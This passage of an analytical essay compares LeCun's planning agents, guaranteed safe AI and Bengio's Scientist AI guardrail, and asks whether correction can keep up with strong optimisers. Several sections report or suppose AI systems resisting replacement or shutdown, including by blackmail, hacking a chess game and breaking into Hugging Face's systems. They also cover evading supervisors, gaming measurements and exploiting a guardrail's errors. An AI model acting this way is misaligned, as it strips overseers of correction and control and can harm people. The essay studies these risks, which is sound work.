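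*V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025), a paper LeCun co-wrote, reports the most direct test of his planning loop on real robots. The researchers first trained an encoder, a network that turns video into an internal representation, on more than a million hours of internet video. They then froze the encoder and trained a predictor on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm to predict how the arm's movements would change the representation.

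A person gives the model an image of the goal. The planner samples 800 possible actions, concentrates the next samples around the best ones, and repeats this ten times. It then chooses the action whose predicted result is closest to the goal image in the encoder's representation. Computing each action takes 16 seconds, and after each action the planner starts again from a new camera picture.

Assran and colleagues tested the system on robot arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data, running each task ten times in each laboratory. They compared it with Octo, a model that imitates recorded robot movements without planning.

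| Task | V-JEPA 2 with planning | Octo |
|--|--|--|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up and place a box | 65% | 10% |

The reaching results show that replanning can make up for a model error. In one example, the action the model rated best was only about half as long as the movement needed to reach the goal. Replanning can still bring the arm to its target, as it did with the scalar plant whose actions had half the predicted strength. In three reaching tests, the arm moved closer with every step and ended less than 4 centimetres from the goal.

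The system also has safeguards against errors that replanning can't correct. The planner is not allowed to move the arm more than about 13 centimetres at a time, because larger movements were rare in the training data and the model predicts them less reliably. For picking up and placing an object, people supply images of two intermediate goals, so the planner never needs the model's less accurate long-range predictions.

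This system does not update its model during use. When the camera does not show the robot's base, the model can't reliably tell which direction a command will move the arm. The researchers manually tried camera positions until they found one that worked for all the experiments. The tests support the claim that an agent can plan with a model learned mainly from video, but they don't test LeCun's plans for correcting the model, and the system has no intrinsic drives or guardrails. A search over 8,000 short movements is also a weak test of whether a planner will exploit its model's errors.

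### Byrnes's objection

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2023) argues in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* that the agent would be dangerous even if the planner worked well and the world model were accurate, because nobody knows what to put in the intrinsic cost module.

Some of LeCun's suggested drives work against human control. An agent that dislikes running out of energy has a reason to make sure people can't stop it from recharging, and a curious agent has a reason to secure interesting things to do without asking permission. Byrnes says that removing these drives wouldn't be enough, because most goals, including useful ones such as designing a better solar cell, give an agent similar reasons to acquire power.

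The drives towards kindness would therefore have to outweigh the others. LeCun describes the kindness drives in only a few phrases, so Byrnes has to guess how they would work. In his version, people watch video from the robot's camera and rate whether anyone nearby is happy, in pain or praising the robot. A neural network learns to predict the ratings, and the developers freeze it inside the cost module. An agent that kept people in bed on a permanent heroin drip, grateful and delirious, might then get a perfect score.

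Byrnes identifies two places where a learned score has to be accurate in situations unlike its training data. The frozen network has to rate whatever the agent perceives in the future, and the critic has to score plans that nobody has tried. The planner makes both problems worse by seeking out plans that are scored wrongly. For example, the agent might edit a film until its texture happens to trigger the "happy people" rating, then want to watch it forever.

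Observations inside the loop can correct the critic's error but not the frozen network's. If the agent carries out a plan whose cost the critic underestimated, the critic can learn from the intrinsic cost that results. If the frozen network rates the film too highly, watching the film produces the same high rating again, and LeCun's requirement that the intrinsic cost never change rules out retraining the network.

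One reader replied that the cost module would probably receive the world model's internal representation of a scene, not raw video, so the edited film might fool it less easily. Byrnes agreed that this could help with the frozen network, but pointed out that the representation changes as the world model learns, whereas the cost module is supposed to stay fixed. Suppose the cost module reads the third number in the representation as the distance to the nearest person and penalises small values. If retraining makes that number represent the room's brightness, the unchanged cost module will make the robot avoid dark rooms instead of keeping its distance from people.

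V-JEPA 2 avoids this by freezing its encoder, so a goal image always has the same representation. But the system can then never learn to represent anything the encoder leaves out. Another reader proposed slowing the world model's learning until the cost module, other safeguards and human understanding could keep up, perhaps so much that the model would change little over five years. The agent would then lose most of the benefit of correcting its mistakes as they appear. *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* (2023) is more hopeful and suggests changes to the architecture to address Byrnes's objections.

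Byrnes also considers penalising plans that differ too much from the agent's past experience. He thinks the idea may have some merit, but that its obvious versions would stop the agent from learning new things or doing research. He often cites human kindness as evidence that a safe cost function probably exists, and his argument does not rule one out, but he doubts that developers can put off finding one until the rest of the system works.

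### Proof before action

In 2024 Dalrymple, Joar Skalse, Bengio and others proposed "guaranteed safe AI", which relies mainly on protection applied before the system acts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, and a specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier must produce a checkable proof that the system meets the specification as long as the world behaves as the model allows.

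The model can predict a range of outcomes instead of a single one, with the range wide enough to include the engineers' uncertainty, just as tube MPC plans for every disturbance within a fixed bound. In the earlier scalar plant, the controller chooses *u* = −*x* and each action has *b* times its predicted effect. If the model specifies only a range for *b*, from 0.5 to 1.5, the distance from the target at least halves with every step. A verifier can therefore prove that a plant starting within 10 units of the target stays within 10 units, even if the exact value of *b* is unknown.

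Whether the proof still holds after new data arrive depends on how the model changes. If the engineers narrow the range to between 0.8 and 1.2, the old proof still holds, because it covered every value in the new range. If they discover that *b* could be as high as 2.5, the old proof no longer covers the plant, and in the worst case the old controller makes each deviation 50% larger. They then need a new proof and a new controller, such as *u* = −0.6*x*, which shrinks the deviation by at least 30% per step across the wider range. Until the verifier approves the new controller, the system has no guarantee for the added values. An agent that refits its model after every action would need a model flexible enough to cover the revisions in advance, or a verifier fast enough to keep up with them.

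The proposal also includes a runtime monitor, which compares observations with what the model allows. If they disagree, it hands control to a simpler system that keeps the plant safe. In the example, suppose the plant is at 10 and the model still puts *b* between 0.5 and 1.5, but *b* is really 2.5. The controller chooses −10, for which the model allows a next state between −5 and 5, but the plant goes to −15. The monitor detects the error at once and switches to a fallback that does nothing. This holds the plant at −15, which is already outside its safe limit.

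If actions were limited to 2 units, the model would allow a next state between 7 and 9, but the plant would go to 5. The monitor would detect the same error while the plant was still safe. At the door with a cliff behind it, the monitor would detect nothing before the fall. A monitor therefore works best when the system takes small steps and has a safe fallback from every state it might reach.

In 2024 the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) launched a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI, led by Dalrymple, to develop this approach. It planned to use AI systems to help experts write models and proofs that people could audit. Possible applications included managing electricity grids, where engineers know the physics well and can measure most of what matters. Writing a model with trustworthy bounds is much harder when the system affects how people behave, as the government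 did when it used the Phillips curve. The verifier also can't detect a harm that the specification leaves out.

Engineers already use proofs about models, safety monitors and backup controllers in narrower systems. Dalrymple and colleagues propose extending these to general-purpose AI. Their 2024 paper sets out a framework but does not report results from building such a system.

### Bengio's cautious predictor

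Bengio's proposal, Scientist AI, removes the planner from the core of the system. *Introducing LawZero*, the post announcing his research organisation, cites a test in which an AI model blackmailed an engineer to avoid being replaced, and another in which a model losing at chess hacked the computer to win. Bengio sees these as early warnings about systems that pursue goals. A Scientist AI would have no goals of its own and would only estimate how likely statements are to be true.

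In the design that Bengio and others published in 2025, one part of the system generates theories that could explain the available data, and another uses them to answer questions. Each theory is a possible world model, weighted by how plausible it was beforehand and how well it fits the data. The system updates these weights when it gets new data, but it has no plan of its own to revise.

Averaging over several theories weakens model exploitation because an error in one theory affects a plan's estimated value only in proportion to that theory's weight. Suppose one theory has a weight of 60% and another 40%. A risky plan is worth 100 under the first and −100 under the second, while a safe plan is worth 30 under both. A planner that uses only the more probable theory chooses the risky plan. Averaging over both theories gives the risky plan a value of 20, so the planner chooses the safe one.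 Averaging over an ensemble of networks has a similar effect, but the networks may share a mistake, whereas Bengio's theories are supposed to explain the data in different ways.

A predictor doesn't search for plans that exploit its own errors, but most customers want AI systems that act. Bengio accepts this in an interview with Robert Wiblin, and in the short term he wants to use the predictor to improve the guardrails that companies already place around AI agents they don't trust. When an agent proposes an action, the predictor estimates the chance of harm, and the guardrail blocks the action if that chance is too high.

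In 2024 Bengio, Michael Cohen and others worked out how such a guardrail could account for uncertainty about which theory is true. It should find the plausible theories and judge the action by the one that predicts the greatest risk of harm, instead of by their average. The difficulty is deciding how little weight a theory can have and still count as plausible.

Under Bayesian updating, if the true theory is on the list, the reciprocal of its weight does not rise on average as data come in. The chance that the weight ever falls to a twentieth of its starting value is therefore at most one in twenty. If the true theory starts with a weight of 1%, there is at least a 95% chance that its weight always stays above 0.05%. A guardrail that checks every theory above that level will usually check the true one. Suppose it blocks any action to which at least one of these theories gives more than a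 1% chance of harm. As long as the true theory is among them, any action the guardrail allows has at most a 1% chance of causing harm.

This holds even if the agent's own actions determine what data it gets. The shop owner stayed at the wrong price because she kept only one of the lines that fitted her sales. This method also keeps the true line, because it fits those sales equally well.

This makes the guardrail very cautious. Up to 2,000 theories could have a weight of 0.05% or more, and any of them could block an action. If the true theory started at a weight of one in a million, the guardrail would have to include theories with weights as low as one in 20 million, and some absurd theory would probably block almost any action. If the true theory isn't on the list, which is the Bayesian form of structural error, the guarantee no longer holds.

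A real system would also have to approximate the theories' weights with neural networks, because there are too many theories to calculate the weights exactly. An agent that searches for actions the guardrail will allow may then find the approximation's mistakes. If the guardrail wrongly passes one harmful action in 10,000, and its mistakes are independent, an agent that submits 10,000 harmful actions has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. Bengio and his co-authors say that turning their results into practical guardrails is an open problem. Fortune (2026) reported in January that his team was researching how to build a system whose main purpose is to understand the world, not to act in it.

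### The same door under each proposal

| | LeCun's agent | Guaranteed safe AI | Scientist AI as a guardrail |
|--|--|--|--|
| What the system replans | Its actions, after each step or few steps | Whatever the verified controller replans | Nothing; the agent it checks may replan |
| What it updates | World model and critic | World model, with a new proof if the old one no longer covers it | The weights on rival theories |
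| What stays fixed | Intrinsic drives | The specification | The definition of harm and the acceptable risk |
| Main protection against model error | Correction after a wrong prediction | Bounds set before acting, with a fallback | Caution while plausible theories disagree |
| Evidence so far | Robot tests of replanning with a fixed model | Proofs and monitors in narrower engineered systems | Theorems that assume the true theory is on the list |

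Suppose an agent's best model predicts a prize behind a door four steps away, but the door is only painted on a wall. LeCun's agent would lose a few steps' reward, correct its model and turn back. A verifier might also allow the attempt, since pushing a wall does no harm. A guardrail that gives some weight to the theory that the door opens onto a cliff would stop the agent, so the agent would never learn that there was no cliff.

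If there really is a cliff, that guardrail saves the agent. A verifier whose model allows for a drop also saves it, because the verifier can't prove the plan safe. LeCun's agent survives only if it has already learned enough about doors and cliffs from observation to predict the fall.

The agent need not stay cautious forever, because someone can gather evidence without sending it through the door. They could lower a camera from the other side and, if the pictures show no cliff, reduce the weight on the cliff theory. The proposals can also be combined. Bengio's set of plausible theories could supply the range of outcomes that Dalrymple's verifier has to cover, and an agent like LeCun's could replan within the limits the verifier proves safe. The range would then come from data instead of an engineer's guess, but it would still leave out any danger that none of the theories describes.

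## Can a more capable optimiser outrun correction?

An agent that relies on correcting its model after a wrong prediction needs the correction to come in time. Pessimists argue that a sufficiently capable optimiser will find its model's errors and act on them before anyone or anything can correct them. Their argument has four premises:

- The planner searches its model at the speed of a computer, but evidence arrives only as fast as events happen in the world.
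- A stronger search reaches stranger plans, about which the model has the least data.
- Some errors do permanent damage, and others leave no visible trace.
- An agent may influence the observations or the people that would correct it.

Christiano (*What failure looks like*, 2019) and Wentworth (*Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, 2022) defend versions of most of these premises, and Maier and colleagues add a mathematical argument about strong optimisation. They write about AI in general, and in their accounts people do most of the correcting, so their arguments only partly apply to a planner that updates its own world model.

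Wentworth describes ordinary engineering as a loop in which people try a design, see what goes wrong and improve it. He expects humanity to survive if this loop works for AI, so he wants safety researchers to concentrate on the cases where it fails. That is a reason to study those cases, but it does not show that they are likely.

### The cost of learning from every mistake

Suppose a planner can find *K* exploitable errors in its model and loses at most *c* in reward to each one before something fixes it. If every repair lasts and introduces no new error, the total loss is at most *K*·*c*. The agent lost nine steps' reward to the painted door, so it would lose at most 900 steps' reward to 100 such doors, which is less than 0.1% of what it earns in a million steps at home. A faster planner may reach all the doors early, but the total loss stays the same.

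The bound assumes that each repair removes an error, but the government that refitted its Phillips curve corrected its predictions in every round and its losses still grew. The bound also assumes that the agent survives every error. If each error independently has a probability *p* of being unrecoverable, the chance of surviving all *K* is (1 − *p*)*ᴷ*.

| Number of errors, *K* | Survival if *p* is 1% | Survival if *p* is 0.1% |
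|--|--|--|
| 10 | 90% | 99% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% |

For small *p*, the chance of survival depends almost entirely on *p*·*K*, the expected number of unrecoverable errors. To survive 100 errors with 99% probability, an agent needs a *p* of about one in 10,000 or lower. Learning from recoverable errors does not help if an unrecoverable one comes before the model is good enough.

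A good safety record is still evidence of safety. Suppose *p*, the chance that an error is fatal, is equally likely to be 0 or 2%. The chance of surviving 100 errors is then 57%, and an agent that has survived them can be 88% confident that *p* is 0. But this reasoning covers only errors of the kind the agent has already met, so surviving 100 errors about painted doors provides little evidence that it would survive an error about a cliff.

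### Fast search and slow evidence

The planner that controlled a robot arm with V-JEPA 2 got one new picture for every 8,000 movements it compared. On a computer a thousand times faster, it could compare 8 million movements in the same time but would still get only one picture. For a system whose deviations grow on their own, the data-rate theorem gives the exact amount of information the controller needs at each step to keep them bounded.

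However, searching does no harm until the planner acts, and in model predictive control (MPC) the planner takes only one action per observation. The bound of Arumugam and colleagues showed that a larger search does not need proportionally more evidence, provided the data cover all the relevant actions.

The difference in speed matters much more when an action's consequences take a long time to appear. Wentworth's example is leaded petrol, which made engines run more smoothly. A laboratory test would have had to run for decades on a large scale to reveal the harm to people. If a product's side effects take 20 years to appear, a company that launches one new product a year will have launched 20 before it sees the first result. If better search lets it launch ten a year, it will have launched 200. A regulator could counter this by allowing only one launch every five years, or four in 20 years,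 but the public would also wait longer for the good products.

The people who oversee a fast system can also delay its correction. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the relevant activity began on 8 July and the compromise took place between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July and began containment on 20 July, a week after the compromise. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) also describes a hack that lasted several days, while Greenblatt (2026), summarising that investigation, reports that the agents finished one early stage of their work within four hours. Earlier observations had not led to a lasting correction. OpenAI says an alert on 27 June prompted an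 investigation, but its staff advised that they did not need to stop the test run. The company took a compromised internal service offline on 5 July and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. The incident is weak evidence about planners with explicit world models, because the agents were language models with no separate model whose predictions could be compared with events. OpenAI also says the agents were trying to solve their test tasks, and their actions worked in the real world rather than only in a faulty model.

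### Stranger plans

Whether a wider search helps depends on how often the model makes very large errors. Suppose the true values of plans follow a standard normal distribution, and the model predicts the value of 999 plans in 1,000 exactly. It overvalues the remaining one by an amount so large and variable that the plan's true value hardly affects its rank.

| Plans compared | Chance that at least one is grossly overvalued | Average real value of the chosen plan |
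|--|--|--|
| 10 | 1% | 1.5 |
| 100 | 10% | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.2 |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 0 |

Widening the search helps the planner at first, but widening it further erases the entire gain. If the noise had been normally distributed, as in the example of the optimizer's curse, the real value would have kept rising as the search widened.

Maier and colleagues cite recent proofs of a similar turning point for training objectives. Harder optimisation continues to help if very large discrepancies between the true goal and the score that training maximises are rarer than very large values of the true goal. As very large discrepancies become relatively more common, further optimisation becomes useless, then harmful, and in some cases the loss has no limit. The proofs cover particular families of probability distributions. Maier and colleagues consider the harmful case a plausible default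 for general-purpose AI, because the score leaves so many things unconstrained.

They also argue that nobody can locate the turning point in advance, because that would require a formal description of what people really want. They therefore call for a limit on optimisation, which developers could impose by stopping training early or restricting what the AI system can represent. But a developer who cannot locate the turning point cannot tell whether a given limit is low enough.

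Their argument is weaker for world models, because a planner can compare its predictions with what happens. In the table, someone testing a planner with 100 plans would find a grossly overvalued one in about one trial in ten. Its failure would show what to look for before anyone tried 1,000. This works if the failures are survivable and the tester widens the search gradually. A tester who ran 20 trials with ten plans each would have an 82% chance of seeing nothing wrong, and might then go straight to 10,000 plans.

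A more capable system may also learn a better model from the same data, so the number of errors it can exploit need not rise with the strength of its search. The outcome depends on whether the model or the search improves faster, and the experiments with learned models do not settle this, because their planners searched so little. Designers can meanwhile keep the planner close to situations the model has learned about, as V-JEPA 2 does by limiting the length of each movement. They have to measure distance in a way that reflects danger, though, because a step through a door onto a cliff is no longer than a step through any other door.

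Strong optimisers have so far worked mostly by trial and correction. Companies try products and drop the ones that fail, and Wentworth agrees that people are good at iterative design and that it works in most fields. A planner that relied on thought alone would often choose plans that failed to achieve its own goals. To be dangerous over a long period, it would need a mostly accurate model, which it would probably get by correcting its mistakes. This counts against the idea that a planner could be both extremely effective and constantly misled. But the model only has to be accurate about what affects the planner's score, and errors about anything else, including harm to people, would not make the planner less effective.

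### Errors that leave no trace

When a planner exploits an error in its model, the result usually falls short of the prediction and exposes the error, whereas a pessimistic error leads the planner to avoid the actions that would expose it. Wentworth gives examples in which harm occurs even though the predicted result comes true. In one, a person asks an AI system to design a cheap fusion generator for a garage. The generator works as promised, and the plans spread around the world. Nobody had asked the system whether people could easily turn the generator into a bomb, although it would have told them that they could.

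More data on the generator's performance would not expose this problem, because the prediction about performance was correct. The system's world model also contained the missing fact. The mistake was in the choice of question, which is closer to a wrong objective than to a wrong world model, but a correction process that starts only when a prediction fails would still miss it.

Asking an AI system which questions matter helps only if people can judge the answer. Wentworth imagines a medieval lord watching an enemy make gunpowder. One adviser says the powder will explode, and another says the procedure is a ritual for seeing distant places. The lord knows too little chemistry to tell which is right, and testing the powder himself would be dangerous.

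People can also remove the evidence of an error without removing the error. In another of Wentworth's examples, a software executive rewards developers for reducing error messages on a dashboard. The developers stop their programs from reporting errors, but the customers' problems continue. Suppose 100 faults each trigger an alarm, and one repair in five only silences the alarm. After 100 repairs the dashboard is clear, but 20 faults remain. If each causes a loss of 1 per day, the total loss over ten years is 73,000, and the bound *K*·*c* no longer applies because nothing limits *c*.

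Wentworth expects training on human feedback to have the same effect, because it rewards both good behaviour and mistakes that people overlook. Selection alone can favour such mistakes, so the system need not be capable. He considers the objection that organisations have always hidden problems and humanity has survived, and replies that wiping out humanity was hard with twentieth-century capabilities. He therefore accepts that people have survived many undetected errors, and his argument depends on how much damage a single error can do.

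Christiano describes how successful repairs could make people less prepared. If people fix small failures early, they may never see a medium-sized one that would persuade them to pay for stronger protection. The next failure could then involve many AI systems at once, perhaps during a war or a natural disaster, when each breakdown pushes other systems into unfamiliar conditions.

The damage depends heavily on whether systems fail together. Suppose ten automated systems each have a 1% chance of failing in a given year, and society can recover unless all ten fail in the same year. If the failures are independent, the annual chance of all ten failing is one in a hundred billion billion. If a single shock causes them all, the annual chance is 1%, and the chance of avoiding it for a century is 37%. It would be impossible to tell which case applies from a long record of repairing one system at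 a time. Christiano offers his account as a plausible story and says any precise version of it is very unlikely.

### Influencing the correction

In Christiano's account, optimisation also affects the measurements that people use to correct it. One of his examples is a police force that sets out to reduce reported crime. Suppose there are 100 crimes a year and victims report half of them. The police can cut reports from 50 to 40 by preventing 20 crimes or by discouraging 10 victims from reporting. If the second method is easier, a planner that minimises reports will choose it. Reports then fall as predicted, so refitting the model to them reveals no error.

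Christiano says people will be able to improve such measures for a while, but he expects the work to become too complex for human reasoning. People would then automate it, and the automated process would pursue some measurable goal of its own. He thinks there may never be a clear moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong.

A false belief can also give an agent a reason to avoid the people who would stop it. Suppose a supervisor stands on the direct route to the painted door and has a 50% chance of sending the agent home. The model predicts 100 for reaching the door and at most 10 for going home, so the direct route is worth at most 55. A short enough detour around the supervisor is worth 100, so the agent takes it. The more the model exaggerates the prize, the more the agent will give up to avoid the supervisor.

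An agent can resist its supervisor only if its model includes the supervisor, so a more complete model makes resistance possible. But the agent has no similar reason to avoid correcting its model. If the supervisor offered a free look behind the door, a dual controller would accept, and a planner that treated its model as exact would have no reason to refuse. The agent therefore has an incentive to resist mainly when people might stop it or change its objective. An agent that learns its objective from people may also steer what they teach it, like the child who asks only the parent who will say "banker".

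Christiano adds that training may produce systems that seek influence for its own sake, whether or not they plan explicitly, and that behave well because good behaviour earns them more influence. Anyone defending against such systems would need to understand them better than the systems understood the defence. He says he does not know how often this would happen. It might be rare, because training modifies successful systems gradually and could establish good behaviour before they became sophisticated enough to seek influence effectively.

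*Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025) replies to Wentworth by imagining developers who start with a somewhat powerful AI system that they have trained, imperfectly, to accept correction. They watch it closely and test it when it appears to believe nobody is watching. The essay puts the chance of disaster at 25% from sudden jumps in capability, 50% from deception and hidden problems, and 70% from confusion about what the developers want. Multiplying the chances of avoiding each (0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3) gives about an 11% chance of avoiding all three.

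The essay presents these numbers as thinking aloud, and concludes that the project would probably, but not certainly, fail. Multiplying them assumes that the dangers are independent. If the same careful work prevented all three, the chance of success could be as high as 30%, but if avoiding one danger made another more likely, the chance could be close to zero.

Wentworth replies that training selects for answers that make a system appear to be looking for its own faults, and that faking this search may be easier than doing it. The essay compares the developers' task to testing whether a student understands algebra, where each harder test provides some evidence even if none is conclusive. Wentworth doubts that such indirect tests usually measure what people think they do. He accepts that some fields avoid the problem, for example where enough customers can recognise a bad product.

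### LeCun and Russell on repair

*Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces a 2019 Facebook exchange in which LeCun argues for correction. He writes that no one can predict every consequence of a fixed set of incentives, so people must be able to update an objective when bad effects emerge. He expects mistakes, as with early jetliners that lost their wings and early cars without seat belts. But he thinks AI systems will be much easier to correct than people or companies, because engineers can change a machine's objective directly, while laws and education change human behaviour only indirectly.

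Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gave the example of a robot that is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A person might switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that disables the person. Its best plan is to press the button, even though nobody gave it a desire to survive. LeCun replied that designers would have to be remarkably stupid to leave out a safeguard, and compared doing so to building cars without brakes.

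In a version with numbers, the coffee is worth 100 and the person has a 1% chance of switching the robot off. Pressing the button is then worth 1 to the robot, so a penalty of 2 is enough to prevent it. If the task is worth 10,000, the gain is 100 and the same penalty is too small. Designers can set a far larger penalty, but the robot may find a way to avoid being switched off that the penalty does not cover. Richard Mallah, another participant, objects that there are too many such exceptions to add one by one.

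LeCun also points out that Facebook stopped maximising clicks, and later time spent in the app, when these objectives had bad effects. Russell sees the same case as support for his own view, because a company had given a very powerful system the wrong objective. Both points hold, since Facebook did correct the objectives, but only after the system had affected billions of people. Russell also cites climate change. He argues that fossil-fuel companies anticipated global warming five decades earlier and campaigned successfully against a response, so correction failed because companies opposed it, not because evidence was lacking.

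LeCun's jetliner comparison depends on someone surviving to correct the mistake. A crash is unrecoverable for the people on board, but engineers can improve the next aircraft. LeCun thinks the same will hold for AI because he believes that existential threats have to be designed on purpose, and that a specialised defensive machine would beat a general one with similar computing power. Bengio is less confident. He argues that mistakes used to have limited, local effects because the people who made them had little power. As agents become more capable, they can exploit a flawed objective more easily, each flaw does more harm, and people have less time to react.

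Bengio suggests that the disagreement is partly about acceptable risk, and that LeCun and his co-author Tony Zador may be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of fixing the problem. That leaves a one-in-a-thousand risk if the figure covers the whole problem. But if it applies independently to each of 1,000 errors, the chance of fixing them all is about 37%.

### What pacing, better models and stronger search change

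The example again starts with *K* = 100 errors, each with an average loss of 9 and a 1% chance of being unrecoverable. A better model that removes half of the errors reduces *K* to 50, and a stronger search that finds twice as many raises it to 200. With both changes, *K* stays at 100, so the planner is no safer than before.

An agent's speed affects both the average damage from an error and the chance that the damage becomes permanent. Suppose overseers are equally likely to notice an active error in any hour, and have a 1% chance of missing it until the damage is permanent. If the agent does the same thing at half the speed, the overseers have twice as long to notice, and the chance that they miss it falls to 1% of 1%, or 0.01%. At twice the speed, the chance rises to 10%. The average damage from an error rises and falls roughly in proportion to the speed.

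| Change | Errors, *K* | Average cost, *c* | Chance of being unrecoverable, *p* | Total cost, *K*·*c* | Chance of surviving all |
|--|--|--|--|--|--|
| None | 100 | 9 | 1% | 900 | 37% |
| Better model | 50 | 9 | 1% | 450 | 61% |
| Stronger search | 200 | 9 | 1% | 1,800 | 13% |
| Better model and stronger search | 100 | 9 | 1% | 900 | 37% |
| Half the speed | 100 | 4.5 | 0.01% | 450 | 99% |
| Twice the speed | 100 | 18 | 10% | 1,800 | 0.003% |

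In this example, slowing down helps far more than improving the model, because the extra time reduces the danger of every error. This assumes the overseers have a steady chance of noticing each error. If an error leaves no trace, they will miss it at any speed. If a single action can cause irreversible harm, slowing down helps only if someone can see the harm coming. Keeping actions reversible lowers *p* even when nobody notices the error in time.

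Competition also makes pacing harder to sustain. Christiano expects states that slow down to fall behind quickly, both economically and militarily. Owners may also lose the benefit of a better model by trusting it with more dangerous tasks. If halving the number of errors persuades them to accept tasks on which each error has a 2% chance of being unrecoverable, the chance of survival falls from 61% to 36%, slightly below its level before the model improved.
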